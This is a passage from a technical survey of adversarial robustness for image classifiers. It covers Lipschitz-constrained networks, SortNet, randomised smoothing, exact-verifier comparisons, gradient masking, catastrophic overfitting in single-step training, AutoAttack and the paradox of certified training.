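Computing the smallest valid L for a deep network is hard, but multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper bound. For Euclidean (straight-line) distance, a linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, and a ReLU's constant is 1. The small network's two linear layers have constants √2 and √10. Their product is 4.47 instead of 3, which reduces the radius at x = 0 to 0.45. These overestimates multiply with depth, so the product for an ordinary deep network is usually too large to be useful.

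Researchers therefore build networks from layers whose Lipschitz constants are at most 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do this. A penalty in the training loss can push each weight matrix towards being orthogonal, which means it preserves the length of every vector, but the trained matrix may not be exactly orthogonal. Other methods compute the weights from unrestricted parameters with a formula that always gives a valid matrix. For instance, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for any square matrix θ. The optimiser can also move directly from one orthogonal matrix to another.

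ReLUs can limit the slope of such networks too much. For example, |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but both linear layers then have a Lipschitz constant of √2. Scaling each constant down to 1 leaves |x|/2, which has half the permitted slope. Many Lipschitz networks avoid this loss by sorting their units in pairs or taking the absolute value of some of them. Brau and colleagues also cite a 2025 proof that ReLUs are sufficient, at least for networks with a single output, if layers add their input back to their output.

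When the full list of scores has a Lipschitz constant of 1, moving the input a distance ε can change a margin by up to √2ε, because one score can fall while another rises. A margin of m at the original input therefore stays at least m − √2ε everywhere within distance ε. A common training loss subtracts √2ε from the correct class's score before computing the loss as usual. This gives a certified bound on the worst-case loss, as IBP training does, but without computing bounds for every unit in the network.

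A large margin alone does little to prove that a network is robust. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of at most 0.07 removed all of it. For a Lipschitz network, the certified radius around the same image was 0.24.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents the largest such networks. Its optimiser keeps the weights orthogonal, and shifts that move some channels by one pixel replace convolutions. The paper proves that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes the convolution a shift with a possible change of sign.

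Trained with added synthetic images, a LipNeXt network with 512 million parameters classified 92.7 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. It certified 81.7 per cent at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 and 55.8 per cent at 108/255. On ImageNet, networks with two billion parameters certified 41.2 per cent at 36/255 and 22.4 per cent at a radius of 1, where the best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison had certified 14.2 per cent.

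This approach has not carried over well to transformers. Their attention layers multiply the input by weights that depend on the input, so the layers' slope has no upper limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

The certificates also depend on computing L correctly. A common way to estimate a matrix's largest stretch approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives too small a constant and too large a radius. If a program took the constant of each of ten layers to be 1 when it was actually 1.1, it would overstate every radius by a factor of 2.6. Brau and colleagues describe an audit that found exploitable errors in one published certifier. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42 per cent of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. They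 also caution that LipNeXt trains in low-precision arithmetic, so its constant depends on rounding throughout the process.

### SortNet and the box

Orthogonal layers suit Euclidean distance, but for the box, the Lipschitz constant of a linear unit is the sum of its weights' absolute values. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, proved that keeping this sum at or below 1 severely limits what an ordinary network can represent.

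Zhang, Jiang and colleagues base their argument on simple logical functions such as OR, which tells whether any of d inputs, each 0 or 1, is 1. Different sets of inputs are always a distance of 1 apart, so a classifier with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can certify a radius of ½ around all of them. But if a unit's weights sum to 1, they average only 1/d, so a single 1 hardly affects the output. The researchers show that extra layers, wider layers or other unit-by-unit activations don't solve this. For some datasets of this kind, the certified radius cannot exceed 1/(2d), which is about 0.0006 for the 784 inputs of an MNIST digit.

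Taking the maximum of the inputs computes OR directly, and the maximum cannot change by more than ε if no input does. SortNet, the architecture they propose, generalises this idea. Each unit adds its own constants to its inputs, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest as s₁, s₂ and so on, and outputs

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …, where |w₁| + |w₂| + … ≤ 1.

Sorting the values for every unit would make training slow. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues avoid this by setting wᵢ = (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1). During training, each unit drops each value independently with probability ρ and outputs the largest one left. The average output equals the weighted sum. With values 5, 3 and 1 and ρ = ½, the output is 5 half the time, 3 a quarter of the time and 1 an eighth of the time, for an average of 3.375.

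In De Palma's 2026 comparison, SortNet still had the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with 40.39 per cent against 35.52 per cent for the best ReLU network. It trailed at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet and reduced-size ImageNet. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), extra images from a generative model increased SortNet's 8/255 result from 40.39 to 41.78 per cent.

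### Randomised smoothing

The method of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, works with any network. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, runs many noisy copies through the network and takes a vote. The smoothed classifier is defined as the class the network would choose most often over all possible noise. If that class has probability p, greater than ½, no perturbation of Euclidean length below

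σΦ⁻¹(p)

changes the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ is the normal distribution function and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

The proof avoids searching for the worst input. Moving the input by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. All the proof uses about the network is that it assigns a share p of the original cloud to the winning class. Among all functions with that property, the one that loses the most votes after the move has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Its share falls to

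Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

and the real network cannot do worse. In the example, a move of 0.5 leaves the class with at least 90.8 per cent of the votes, and its majority is safe until r reaches 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also prove that p alone cannot justify a larger radius, because some function with the same p fails just beyond it.

This is another case of the m/L rule. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) prove in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* that, for any network, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Φ⁻¹(p) therefore serves as the margin m, and 1/σ, which is set by the noise, serves as the Lipschitz constant L.

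The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, and the underlying network may be as fragile as before. No one can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each input to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for p. The chance of returning a false radius was at most 0.1 per cent. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the lower limit is 0.99993, so the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ.

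Certifying one ImageNet image this way took 110 seconds, and the evaluation covered 500 images. Predicting a class without certifying a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the program abstained on 12 per cent of images because the vote was too close. An adversary can also make it abstain with a perturbation inside the certified radius.

Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1 per cent chance of a false certificate rules out smoothing for security-critical uses. The amount of computation it needs seems a stronger objection, because reducing that chance to one in a million, still with 100,000 noisy copies of the input, lowers the largest possible radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. Lipschitz certificates have no such stated chance of being false, but software errors can still make them wrong.

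Smoothing also certifies more images at large radii. At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 37 per cent of images in 2019, with a standard accuracy of 57 per cent. LipNeXt certified 22.4 per cent in 2026, with a standard accuracy of 41.0 per cent. More noise allows larger radii but hides detail. At a radius of 3, the best smoothed classifier certified 12 per cent, with a standard accuracy of 44 per cent.

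### Training the smoothed classifier on attacks

Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images. Salman and colleagues added an attack on the smoothed classifier, called SmoothAdv. It looks for the x′ within distance ε of the original image that maximises

−log(average of F(x′ + δ) over the noise δ),

where F is the probability that the network gives the correct class. In training, SmoothAdv estimates the average from between one and eight noise samples and follows its gradient. The network then trains on the attacked image with the same noise samples added.

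SmoothAdv averages the probabilities over the noisy copies before taking the logarithm, and this order affects which input the attack chooses. Suppose there are two classes and four noisy copies. At one candidate input, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 on every copy. At another, it gives 0.95 on three copies and 0.001 on the fourth. Averaging the four separate losses gives 0.92 for the first input and 1.77 for the second, so an attack that maximized this average would choose the second, even though the network classifies three of its four copies correctly. SmoothAdv's loss is 0.92 for the first input and 0.34 for the second, so it chooses the first, where the network misclassifies all four copies. Cohen and colleagues had tried averaging the losses and found such attacks ineffective.

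Training on attacks does not make the certificate less reliable, because the theorem holds regardless of how the network was trained. An attack that misses the worst input may still lead to a weaker certificate, as with mixed losses, and here that means a smaller radius.

SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 49 to 56 per cent on ImageNet and from 43 to 58 per cent on CIFAR-10, where extra training data brought it to 63 per cent. Ordinary adversarial training of the underlying network gave noticeably worse certificates.

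Recent work mostly adds a diffusion model, a generator trained to remove noise, to clean each noisy copy before an existing classifier classifies it. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that the diffusion model estimates the noise inaccurately, and trained the classifier to withstand the resulting errors. It reported the highest certified accuracy yet for Euclidean distance on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

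In tests on 250 ImageNet images, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that using more computation to take five votes for each noisy copy instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered accuracy on unaltered images. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) questions using one noise level for every image. Varying the noise level from image to image requires a new proof, because Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes the same noise level, σ, at every nearby input.

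### A penalty on distance instead of a limit

In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) let the adversary move an input any distance but make it pay for the move. With squared Euclidean distance as the price, the training loss at x becomes

φ(x) = max over x′ of [L(θ; x′, y) − (γ/2)‖x′ − x‖²],

where L is again the loss and γ sets the price. Suppose the slope of the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance. If γ is larger than K, the expression in brackets curves downwards everywhere, so it has a single maximum, which gradient steps find from any starting point.

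This removes two difficulties with PGD training. The attack cannot stop at the wrong maximum, and there are no ties between maxima to make the weight update point the wrong way. Sinha and colleagues prove that training reaches a point where the gradient of the penalised loss is close to zero, at the same rate as ordinary training of a non-convex model. This point need not be the best solution. The proof covers deep networks with smooth activations.

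ReLUs break the smoothness condition. In the small network, the loss rises on both sides of x = 0, with slopes of 0.119 and 0.358. The penalty is flat at x = 0, so there is one local maximum on each side however large γ is. If we replace each ReLU with the smooth function log(1 + e^a), K is at most 3.25, and any γ above 3.25 leaves a single maximum. For a deep network, K is hard to bound, and Sinha and colleagues suggest checking the curvature at each training example, which is only an approximate test.

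The guarantee follows from the definition of φ. The loss at any x′ is at most φ(x) plus the price of moving there. Suppose an adversary moves the data so that the average of ‖x′ − x‖²/2 is at most ρ. Then

average loss after the move ≤ average of φ + γρ.

The guarantee covers every data distribution within a Wasserstein distance of ρ, which here is the smallest average squared distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. Because it limits only the average, it may give little information about a particular image. An adversary that can move every image by 0.1 can instead move one image in 100 by 1 and leave the rest unchanged.

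The inequality holds for each image separately, but a large γ makes it too loose to be much use. With γ = 3.25 and a move of 1, the penalty alone is 1.63, while an input can be misclassified with a loss of only 0.693.

A larger penalty γ also keeps the adversary closer to the original image, because the adversary stops where the slope of the loss equals γ times the distance moved. Sinha and colleagues claim only "small to moderate" robustness. The trainer chooses γ and finds out afterwards how much robustness it gives. Their method took five to ten times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial training.

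### Whether the solvable threat is the right one

A common objection to these methods is that the mathematics determines the threat. Gaussian smoothing certifies a Euclidean ball because the proof yields one, whether or not a real attacker would be limited to it. A ball of radius r contains a box of half-width r/√d, which shrinks as the number of input values d grows. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 1 covers changing every value by only 0.66 of a brightness step. Changing every value by one full step, the kind of change that fooled GoogLeNet, has a Euclidean length of 1.52.

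On small images, the mismatch can be harmless. The table compares SortNet, which certifies the box directly, with SmoothAdv, which was trained with extra data and certified at a radius large enough to contain the box.

| Box on CIFAR-10 | Euclidean radius needed | SmoothAdv certified accuracy | SortNet certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 2/255 | 0.43 | 63% (at radius 0.5) | 56.94% |
| ε = 8/255 | 1.74 | 25% (at radius 1.75) | 40.39% |

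Smoothing gives the better result for the smaller box even though it certifies a different distance, but its guarantee holds only with high probability. SortNet does much better for the larger box. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues cite proofs that smoothing cannot give useful guarantees for boxes much wider than about 1/√d. A partial answer from Cohen and colleagues is that larger images remain recognisable under more noise, so σ can increase with resolution.

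Some harmless changes lie far outside any of these certified radii. Shifting a finely patterned photograph by one pixel, for example, can change many pixel values by almost the full range. Attack-based training has the same problem when its perturbation set is a box, but it is easier to adapt. PGD needs only a gradient and a way to return to the perturbation set, whereas a certificate for a new kind of change usually needs a new proof and sometimes a new architecture.

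## Do attacks come close enough to the true maximum?

Adversarial training adapts easily to new perturbation sets, but this is of little use if the attack misses the worst-case inputs. Researchers disagree about how far attacks fall short of the true maximum loss on a trained network, whether training against an attack widens that gap, and whether attacks maximise the right quantity.

### Comparisons with exact solvers

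On a small network, a complete verifier can find the exact answer, which shows how much an attack missed. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote the problem as a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU that could be either on or off gets a variable that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. For the MNIST networks below, their solver determined whether an attack could succeed on each test image. The last column leaves out images the network misclassified before any change.

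| Training | ε | Error on unaltered images | Error under PGD | True error | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |

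PGD overstated robust accuracy by less than one percentage point at ε = 0.1, but by almost ten at ε = 0.4. The gap was small on a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units at ε = 8/255, where PGD gave an error of 76.52 per cent and the solver bounded the true error between 77.29 and 77.60 per cent.

Tjeng and colleagues also ran PGD from a single random start per image and examined which images it missed. PGD was very successful when the nearest adversarial example was close to the original image, and much less so when it was almost ε away. PGD succeeds only if gradient steps from its starting point lead to a misclassified input, and such starting points are probably scarcer when all the misclassified inputs lie near the edge of the box. The images PGD misses therefore tend to be ones on which the network would have been robust at a slightly smaller ε. This also suggests that someone could cheat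 by training a network whose adversarial examples mostly lie just inside ε, because it would look robust when tested with PGD.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured the shortfall by the size of the change to the input. They used ten MNIST digits and a network with fewer than 100 hidden units. For each digit and each of its nine wrong labels, they ran an attack that looks for the smallest change that produces that label, then used the Reluplex verifier to find the true minimum. Where the verifier finished, the attack came within about 12 per cent of the true minimum on average, but in many cases the minimum was 30 or 40 per cent lower than the attack's result.

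Restarts may not bring an attack closer to the true maximum. Carlini and colleagues found that taking random steps before the attack did not help much. A small step towards the closest adversarial example did lead their attack straight to it, but an attacker without a verifier doesn't know which direction that is.

A stronger version of PGD also missed some examples. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) attacked an adversarially trained MNIST network with 50 steps from each of ten random starts. At ε = 0.1, the network still classified 97.66 per cent of images correctly under this attack, but exact verification showed that only 96.7 per cent were robust. The gap is about one percentage point, but PGD missed more than a third of the vulnerable images that the network had originally classified correctly. The researchers had trained the network for ε = 0.3 but verified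 it at 0.1 because doing so at 0.3 would have taken too long.

Exact comparisons like these are possible only where the problem is fairly easy. Tjeng and colleagues' solver took 3.52 seconds per image on a network trained with Wong and Kolter's bound, but 135.74 seconds on a PGD-trained network with the same architecture. It could only narrow the second network's true error to between 4.21 and 7.21 per cent, while PGD had found an error of 4.10 per cent. Leading adversarially trained networks have tens or hundreds of millions of weights, and no verifier can certify them. We cannot reliably predict from the small networks how far attacks on these larger ones fall short of the true maximum.

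### Gradient masking

Training can lower the loss an attack finds just by making the attack miss high-loss inputs more often. Researchers call this gradient masking when the network becomes hard to attack with gradients but the perturbation set still contains misclassified inputs.

Rounding the input is a crude way to make gradient attacks fail. Suppose the small network with margin 2 − ReLU(x) − 3 ReLU(−x) receives x rounded to the nearest tenth. The output is then a step function of x, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD never moves from x = 0. The input x = −1 still has a margin of −1, so it is still misclassified. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing gradients, then test the resulting input on the real network. A search that compares losses without using gradients could also find the misclassified input.

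Several published defences turned out to have this weakness. Carlini and colleagues report that Athalye and colleagues showed that seven defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, were vulnerable. Tjeng and colleagues describe the attack method as overcoming "obfuscated gradients", another term for masked gradients. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) lists 2018 work by Uesato and colleagues among the stronger attacks that broke earlier defences. These attacks mostly broke other kinds of defence, and PGD training remained among the strongest.

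Carlini and colleagues tested whether PGD training had made their small network more robust or only harder to attack. In the 35 cases that Reluplex settled both with and without adversarial training, the smallest change that caused a misclassification rose from an average of 0.039 to 0.165, about 4.2 times as much. Because Reluplex proved these minimums, no future attack can overturn that result. The attack's average shortfall was 12.3 per cent without adversarial training and 11.2 per cent with it, so training did not widen the gap there.

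Masking can still appear in larger networks. Gowal and colleagues trained one with MART, a variant of adversarial training whose loss differs for misclassified and correctly classified images. The network classified 71.08 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly under 20 steps of PGD, but only 60.63 per cent under a stronger set of attacks.

### How single-step training collapses

Single-step training provides the clearest evidence that training can widen the gap. A network trained this way can become fairly robust and then suddenly lose all its robustness to PGD, a failure Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255 depended heavily on small details of the training attack.

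| Attack used in training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven PGD steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Wong and colleagues concluded that training needs only a rough approximation to the maximum, provided that evaluation uses a strong attack. Their best single-step training run took 12 minutes, compared with 69 for PGD. They suggested that starting the attack at a random point helped by exposing the network to perturbations throughout the box instead of only at its corners.

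*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) tracked the collapse of a network trained with the single-step attack at ε = 8/255. Before the collapse, the PGD loss never exceeded the single-step loss by more than 5 per cent on average. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1 per cent to zero, while accuracy under the single-step attack jumped from 43.5 to 86.7 per cent. Anyone watching only the training attack would have thought the network had suddenly improved.

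In a similar experiment by Robey and colleagues, the final network correctly classified 75.43 per cent of unaltered images and 94.22 per cent of images altered by the single-step attack used in training. That attack was now making images easier to classify. Under a 40-step PGD attack, accuracy was 1.62 per cent.

### The local-linearity explanation

Because the single-step attack treats the loss as linear, a bend in the loss can defeat it. The network can then have a low loss at the corner where the step lands and a high loss on the way there. Suppose the margin is

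z = 2 − 6x + 12 ReLU(x − ½),

with x between −1 and 1. At x = 0 the margin is 2 and the loss rises to the right, so a single full step goes to x = 1. The margin there is also 2, and the attack appears to have done nothing. But at x = ½ the margin is −1. PGD with steps of 0.25 reaches that point on its second step.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this bending with what they call gradient alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at the original image and the gradient at a random point in the box. It is 1 if the loss is linear and about 0 if the two directions are unrelated. In the example above it is 0.5, because the gradient reverses over a quarter of the interval. In their CIFAR-10 network, gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass through the data, at the same time as the collapse.

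The same thing happened in a network with a single layer of four filters, where they could trace the cause to one filter. It had become an edge detector, which amplifies small amounts of noise. Its outputs on the original image were mostly negative, so most of its ReLUs were off, but a little random noise turned nearly half of them on. Setting this filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify a similar cause in deep networks.

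Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments also count against Wong and colleagues' account of the random start. In one, they trained a network with ten PGD steps but moved every final perturbation to a corner of the box. The network reached 50.64 per cent accuracy under attack, compared with 50.48 per cent for ordinary PGD training, so it did not need perturbations from the interior.

They argue that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter on average. If the start is uniform in the box and the step size is a, the root-mean-square change to each coordinate is

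√(ε²/3 + a²/2 − a³/(6ε)).

For ε = 8/255 and a = 10/255, this comes to about 7/255. The loss tends to curve less over a shorter step. Training with a plain step of 7/255, without a random start and with early stopping, gave 45.35 per cent accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60 per cent with the random start.

### Preventing the collapse

A random start only postpones the problem. At a step size of 1.25ε, it let Andriushchenko and Flammarion train without a collapse up to ε = 9/255 instead of 6/255, but accuracy under PGD was zero at 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports an experiment in which a random start delayed the collapse from the 20th pass to the 70th.

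Stopping training just before the collapse preserves some robustness but can lower standard accuracy, which was 71.14 per cent in Wong and colleagues' stopped run. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes switching to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse begins. The network then recovers, even when training uses no random start, although it may collapse again later.

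Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse even at ε = 32/255 and in a run of 200 passes. The penalty depends on a gradient, so training has to differentiate twice, which made it take about three times as long as plain single-step training.

Certified bounds are another remedy because they cover the whole box. In the example with the bent margin, the attack loss is 0.127, but IBP gives a lower bound of −4 on the margin, and therefore an upper bound of 4.018 on the loss. A training loss that includes this bound penalises the bend even when the attack misses it.

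*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with Exp-IBP, the mixed loss that multiplies powers of the attack loss and the IBP loss. An 18-layer residual network was trained on CIFAR-10 for 30 passes, using the plain single-step attack. Without the bound, the network collapsed about halfway through training at ε = 8/255 and had no robustness left by the third pass at 24/255. Exp-IBP and MTL-IBP each prevented both collapses. At 8/255, however, Exp-IBP worked only with settings that made the IBP loss extremely low, and the resulting network was less robust under attack than those trained with the other remedies tested.

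They also introduced ForwAbs, a penalty that takes less compute. It passes interval widths through the network as if there were no ReLUs, multiplying them at each layer by the absolute values of the weights. For the small network's margin, this gives a width of 8, compared with 4 under IBP, but it takes one pass through the network instead of two.

The next table shows CIFAR-10 accuracies under AutoAttack for longer runs at ε = 24/255, with 160 passes and a seven-layer network. N-FGSM is a single-step attack that starts from stronger random noise.

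| Training | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 0.23% |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 14.39% |
| N-FGSM with Exp-IBP | 14.79% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 11.47% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 15.14% |
| PGD, 5 steps, with Exp-IBP | 16.45% |
| IBP alone | 16.73% |

Exp-IBP clearly prevents the collapse, but none of these results is good, since a network that gave every image the same label would score 10 per cent. At the more usual ε = 8/255, ten-step PGD reached 40.14 per cent and IBP alone reached 29.43 per cent. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, ten-step PGD did best even at 24/255, with 6.15 per cent. In another setting, on photographs of house numbers, MTL-IBP caused a collapse that N-FGSM alone had avoided.

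Supporters of adversarial training have a simpler reply, which is to use more attack steps. In these runs, PGD training with five or ten steps did not collapse at any radius. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, training with two steps still collapsed, though at a larger ε than with one step. Gowal and colleagues caution that training with fewer than seven steps often leads to masked gradients unless trainers take special care, and they found no significant benefit from using more than ten.

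This reply works well at the usual radii. Catastrophic overfitting is mainly a problem for people trying to save computing time, and it does not show that PGD training fails in the same way. However, it shows that a low attack loss can be badly misleading when evaluators reuse the training attack.

### Loss or classification error

The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. An attack could find the input with the highest loss in the perturbation set and still miss one that is misclassified, as in the three-class example given for TAPS. Robey and colleagues regard this as a basic flaw in adversarial training.

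Robey and colleagues say that the loss can be arbitrarily large while the network makes no mistake. For cross-entropy, this is possible only if the number of classes grows without limit. With ten classes, the most likely class has a probability of at least 0.1, so a loss above log 10 (2.303) means the network is wrong. A loss below log 2 (0.693) means it is right. Only a loss between those values leaves the answer unclear, and with two classes there is no such range.

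Their alternative gives the attacker and the trainer different objectives. The attacker searches for the lowest value of each margin separately, as TAPS does, and keeps the input with the lowest result. The trainer still minimises cross-entropy at that input, because cross-entropy is an upper bound on the classification error.

This fixes the objective but does not make the search any easier, since gradient steps can still miss the lowest value of any margin.

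The resulting attack, BETA (for "best targeted attack"), is nevertheless effective. On nine highly ranked CIFAR-10 networks, 30 steps of BETA from one start gave accuracies only 0.03 to 0.17 points above those under AutoAttack, which used more steps and restarts. With the same number of steps and starts as BETA, an existing targeted attack from AutoAttack did equally well or slightly better.

Training with BETA gave less clear results. Robey and colleagues tested each network under several attacks at ε = 8/255. The table gives each network's lowest figure, both at its best point during training and at the end.

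| Training attack | Standard accuracy, best point | Lowest accuracy under attack, best point | Lowest accuracy under attack, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80% | 44.81% | 41.12% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

BETA's main improvement over PGD is that it largely avoided robust overfitting, the loss of robustness on test images that PGD-trained networks often show late in training. But when trainers keep the best network from each run instead of the last, ten-step BETA leads ten-step PGD by only 0.68 points. BETA also runs nine searches per image, compared with one for PGD.

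Gowal and colleagues found that changing the attack's objective during training can backfire. They trained larger CIFAR-10 networks with ten-step attacks that maximised one of three objectives: cross-entropy, the margin loss (the highest wrong score minus the correct score), or the KL divergence between the predictions on the altered and original images.

| What the training attack maximised | Standard accuracy | Under 40-step PGD on the margin loss | Under stronger attacks |
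|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 84.85% | 53.87% | 50.80% |
| Margin loss | 85.12% | 54.72% | 48.79% |
| KL divergence | 88.21% | 50.67% | 48.53% |

Gowal and colleagues found that the network trained with the margin loss scored best under the 40-step attack, which maximised the same loss. Under the stronger attacks, it scored two points below the network trained with cross-entropy. When they added extra training images, the margin-trained network's score fell by 6.35 points from the 40-step attack to the stronger attacks, compared with 3.05 for the cross-entropy network. They interpret this as gradient masking.

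The two results don't directly contradict each other. Gowal and colleagues' attack follows whichever wrong class currently has the highest score, whereas BETA searches for each wrong class separately, which may make masking less likely. The network trained with ten-step BETA was only 0.9 points less accurate under the strongest attack in the comparison than under 40-step PGD. Robey and colleagues' argument is convincing for evaluation, where the aim is to find any misclassified input. For training, cross-entropy with enough attack steps remains a reasonable choice, and its theoretical flaw seems to do little harm.

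### AutoAttack and attacks adapted to the defence

Researchers responded to these failures by making evaluation stronger and more uniform. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. One of these maximizes cross-entropy, and the other targets particular wrong classes. The third attack searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, so it can still work when gradients are flat or misleading. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

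Adding more attacks of the same kind now changes little. Gowal and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 network trained without extra images had 58.22 per cent accuracy under 40-step PGD and 57.20 per cent under AutoAttack. Their combination of attacks, which included a targeted attack with 200 steps and ten restarts, lowered accuracy only to 57.14 per cent. All these attacks could still miss the same adversarial inputs, as PGD restarts do in the earlier example with 3,072 inputs.

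A fixed set of attacks can also fail against a defence that the attacks' designers did not anticipate. A careful evaluator therefore studies how the defence works and adapts the attack to it, like the attacker who ignores the rounding step. Tjeng and colleagues mention that Carlini and Wagner defeated several defences in 2017 by writing a new attack loss for each. Another adaptation, correcting for the overconfidence of the text classifier trained with DDi, removed most of that classifier's apparent robustness.

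Researchers still regularly use AutoAttack on image classifiers, including in the 2026 distillation experiments by De Palma and by Melis and colleagues. Attacking language models is difficult in a different way, because text cannot change by tiny amounts.

For some networks, certified bounds limit how much AutoAttack could have missed. In De Palma and colleagues' long runs on CIFAR-10, networks trained with IBP alone had 29.43 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, and IBP certified 29.02 per cent. AutoAttack therefore overstated their robust accuracy by at most 0.41 points on average, and by at most 0.10 points at 16/255 and 0.17 points at 24/255. These networks are unusually easy to analyse, and probably to attack. For the PGD-trained networks in the same experiments, IBP certified no images at ε = 8/255, so it gives no useful limit on how far their measured accuracy of 40.14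 per cent could fall under a better attack.

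## Does a tighter upper bound train a better network?

IBP is the loosest relaxation in common use, yet the IBP-trained networks in that last comparison were easy to certify. Researchers train with IBP and keep the tighter relaxations for verifiers, even though a tighter bound should leave the network freer to classify well, because it penalises fewer failures that no permitted input can cause. In 2026, De Palma still described IBP as the most successful choice for training, and *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (November 2026) repeated that tighter relaxations do not necessarily train better networks.

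### The paradox of certified training

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same network architectures with each of five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. They measured each relaxation's tightness on one ordinarily trained MNIST network by plotting against ε the share of images that the relaxation certified, then taking the area under the curve.

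| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Certified, house numbers, ε = 8/255 | Certified, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 28.9% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 23.6% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | 27.5% | 24.3% |
| Wong and Kolter's | 3.00 | 69.8% | 24.5% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | 23.4% | out of memory |

In the table, hBox tracks linear layers exactly but uses IBP's intervals at every undecided ReLU, and CROWN-IBP uses the tighter bound throughout, without averaging it with IBP's. IBP did best in every column. The only exception elsewhere in the study was a small network for pictures of clothing, where CROWN-IBP certified 41.1 per cent and IBP 40.4.

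Jovanović and colleagues also proved that a perfect optimiser would never produce this result when one relaxation is strictly tighter than another. On the weights where the looser relaxation certifies the most images, the tighter one certifies all of those images too, so on its own best weights it certifies at least as many. Since hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, there must be weights on which hBox certifies at least as many images as IBP ever does, and training did not find them.

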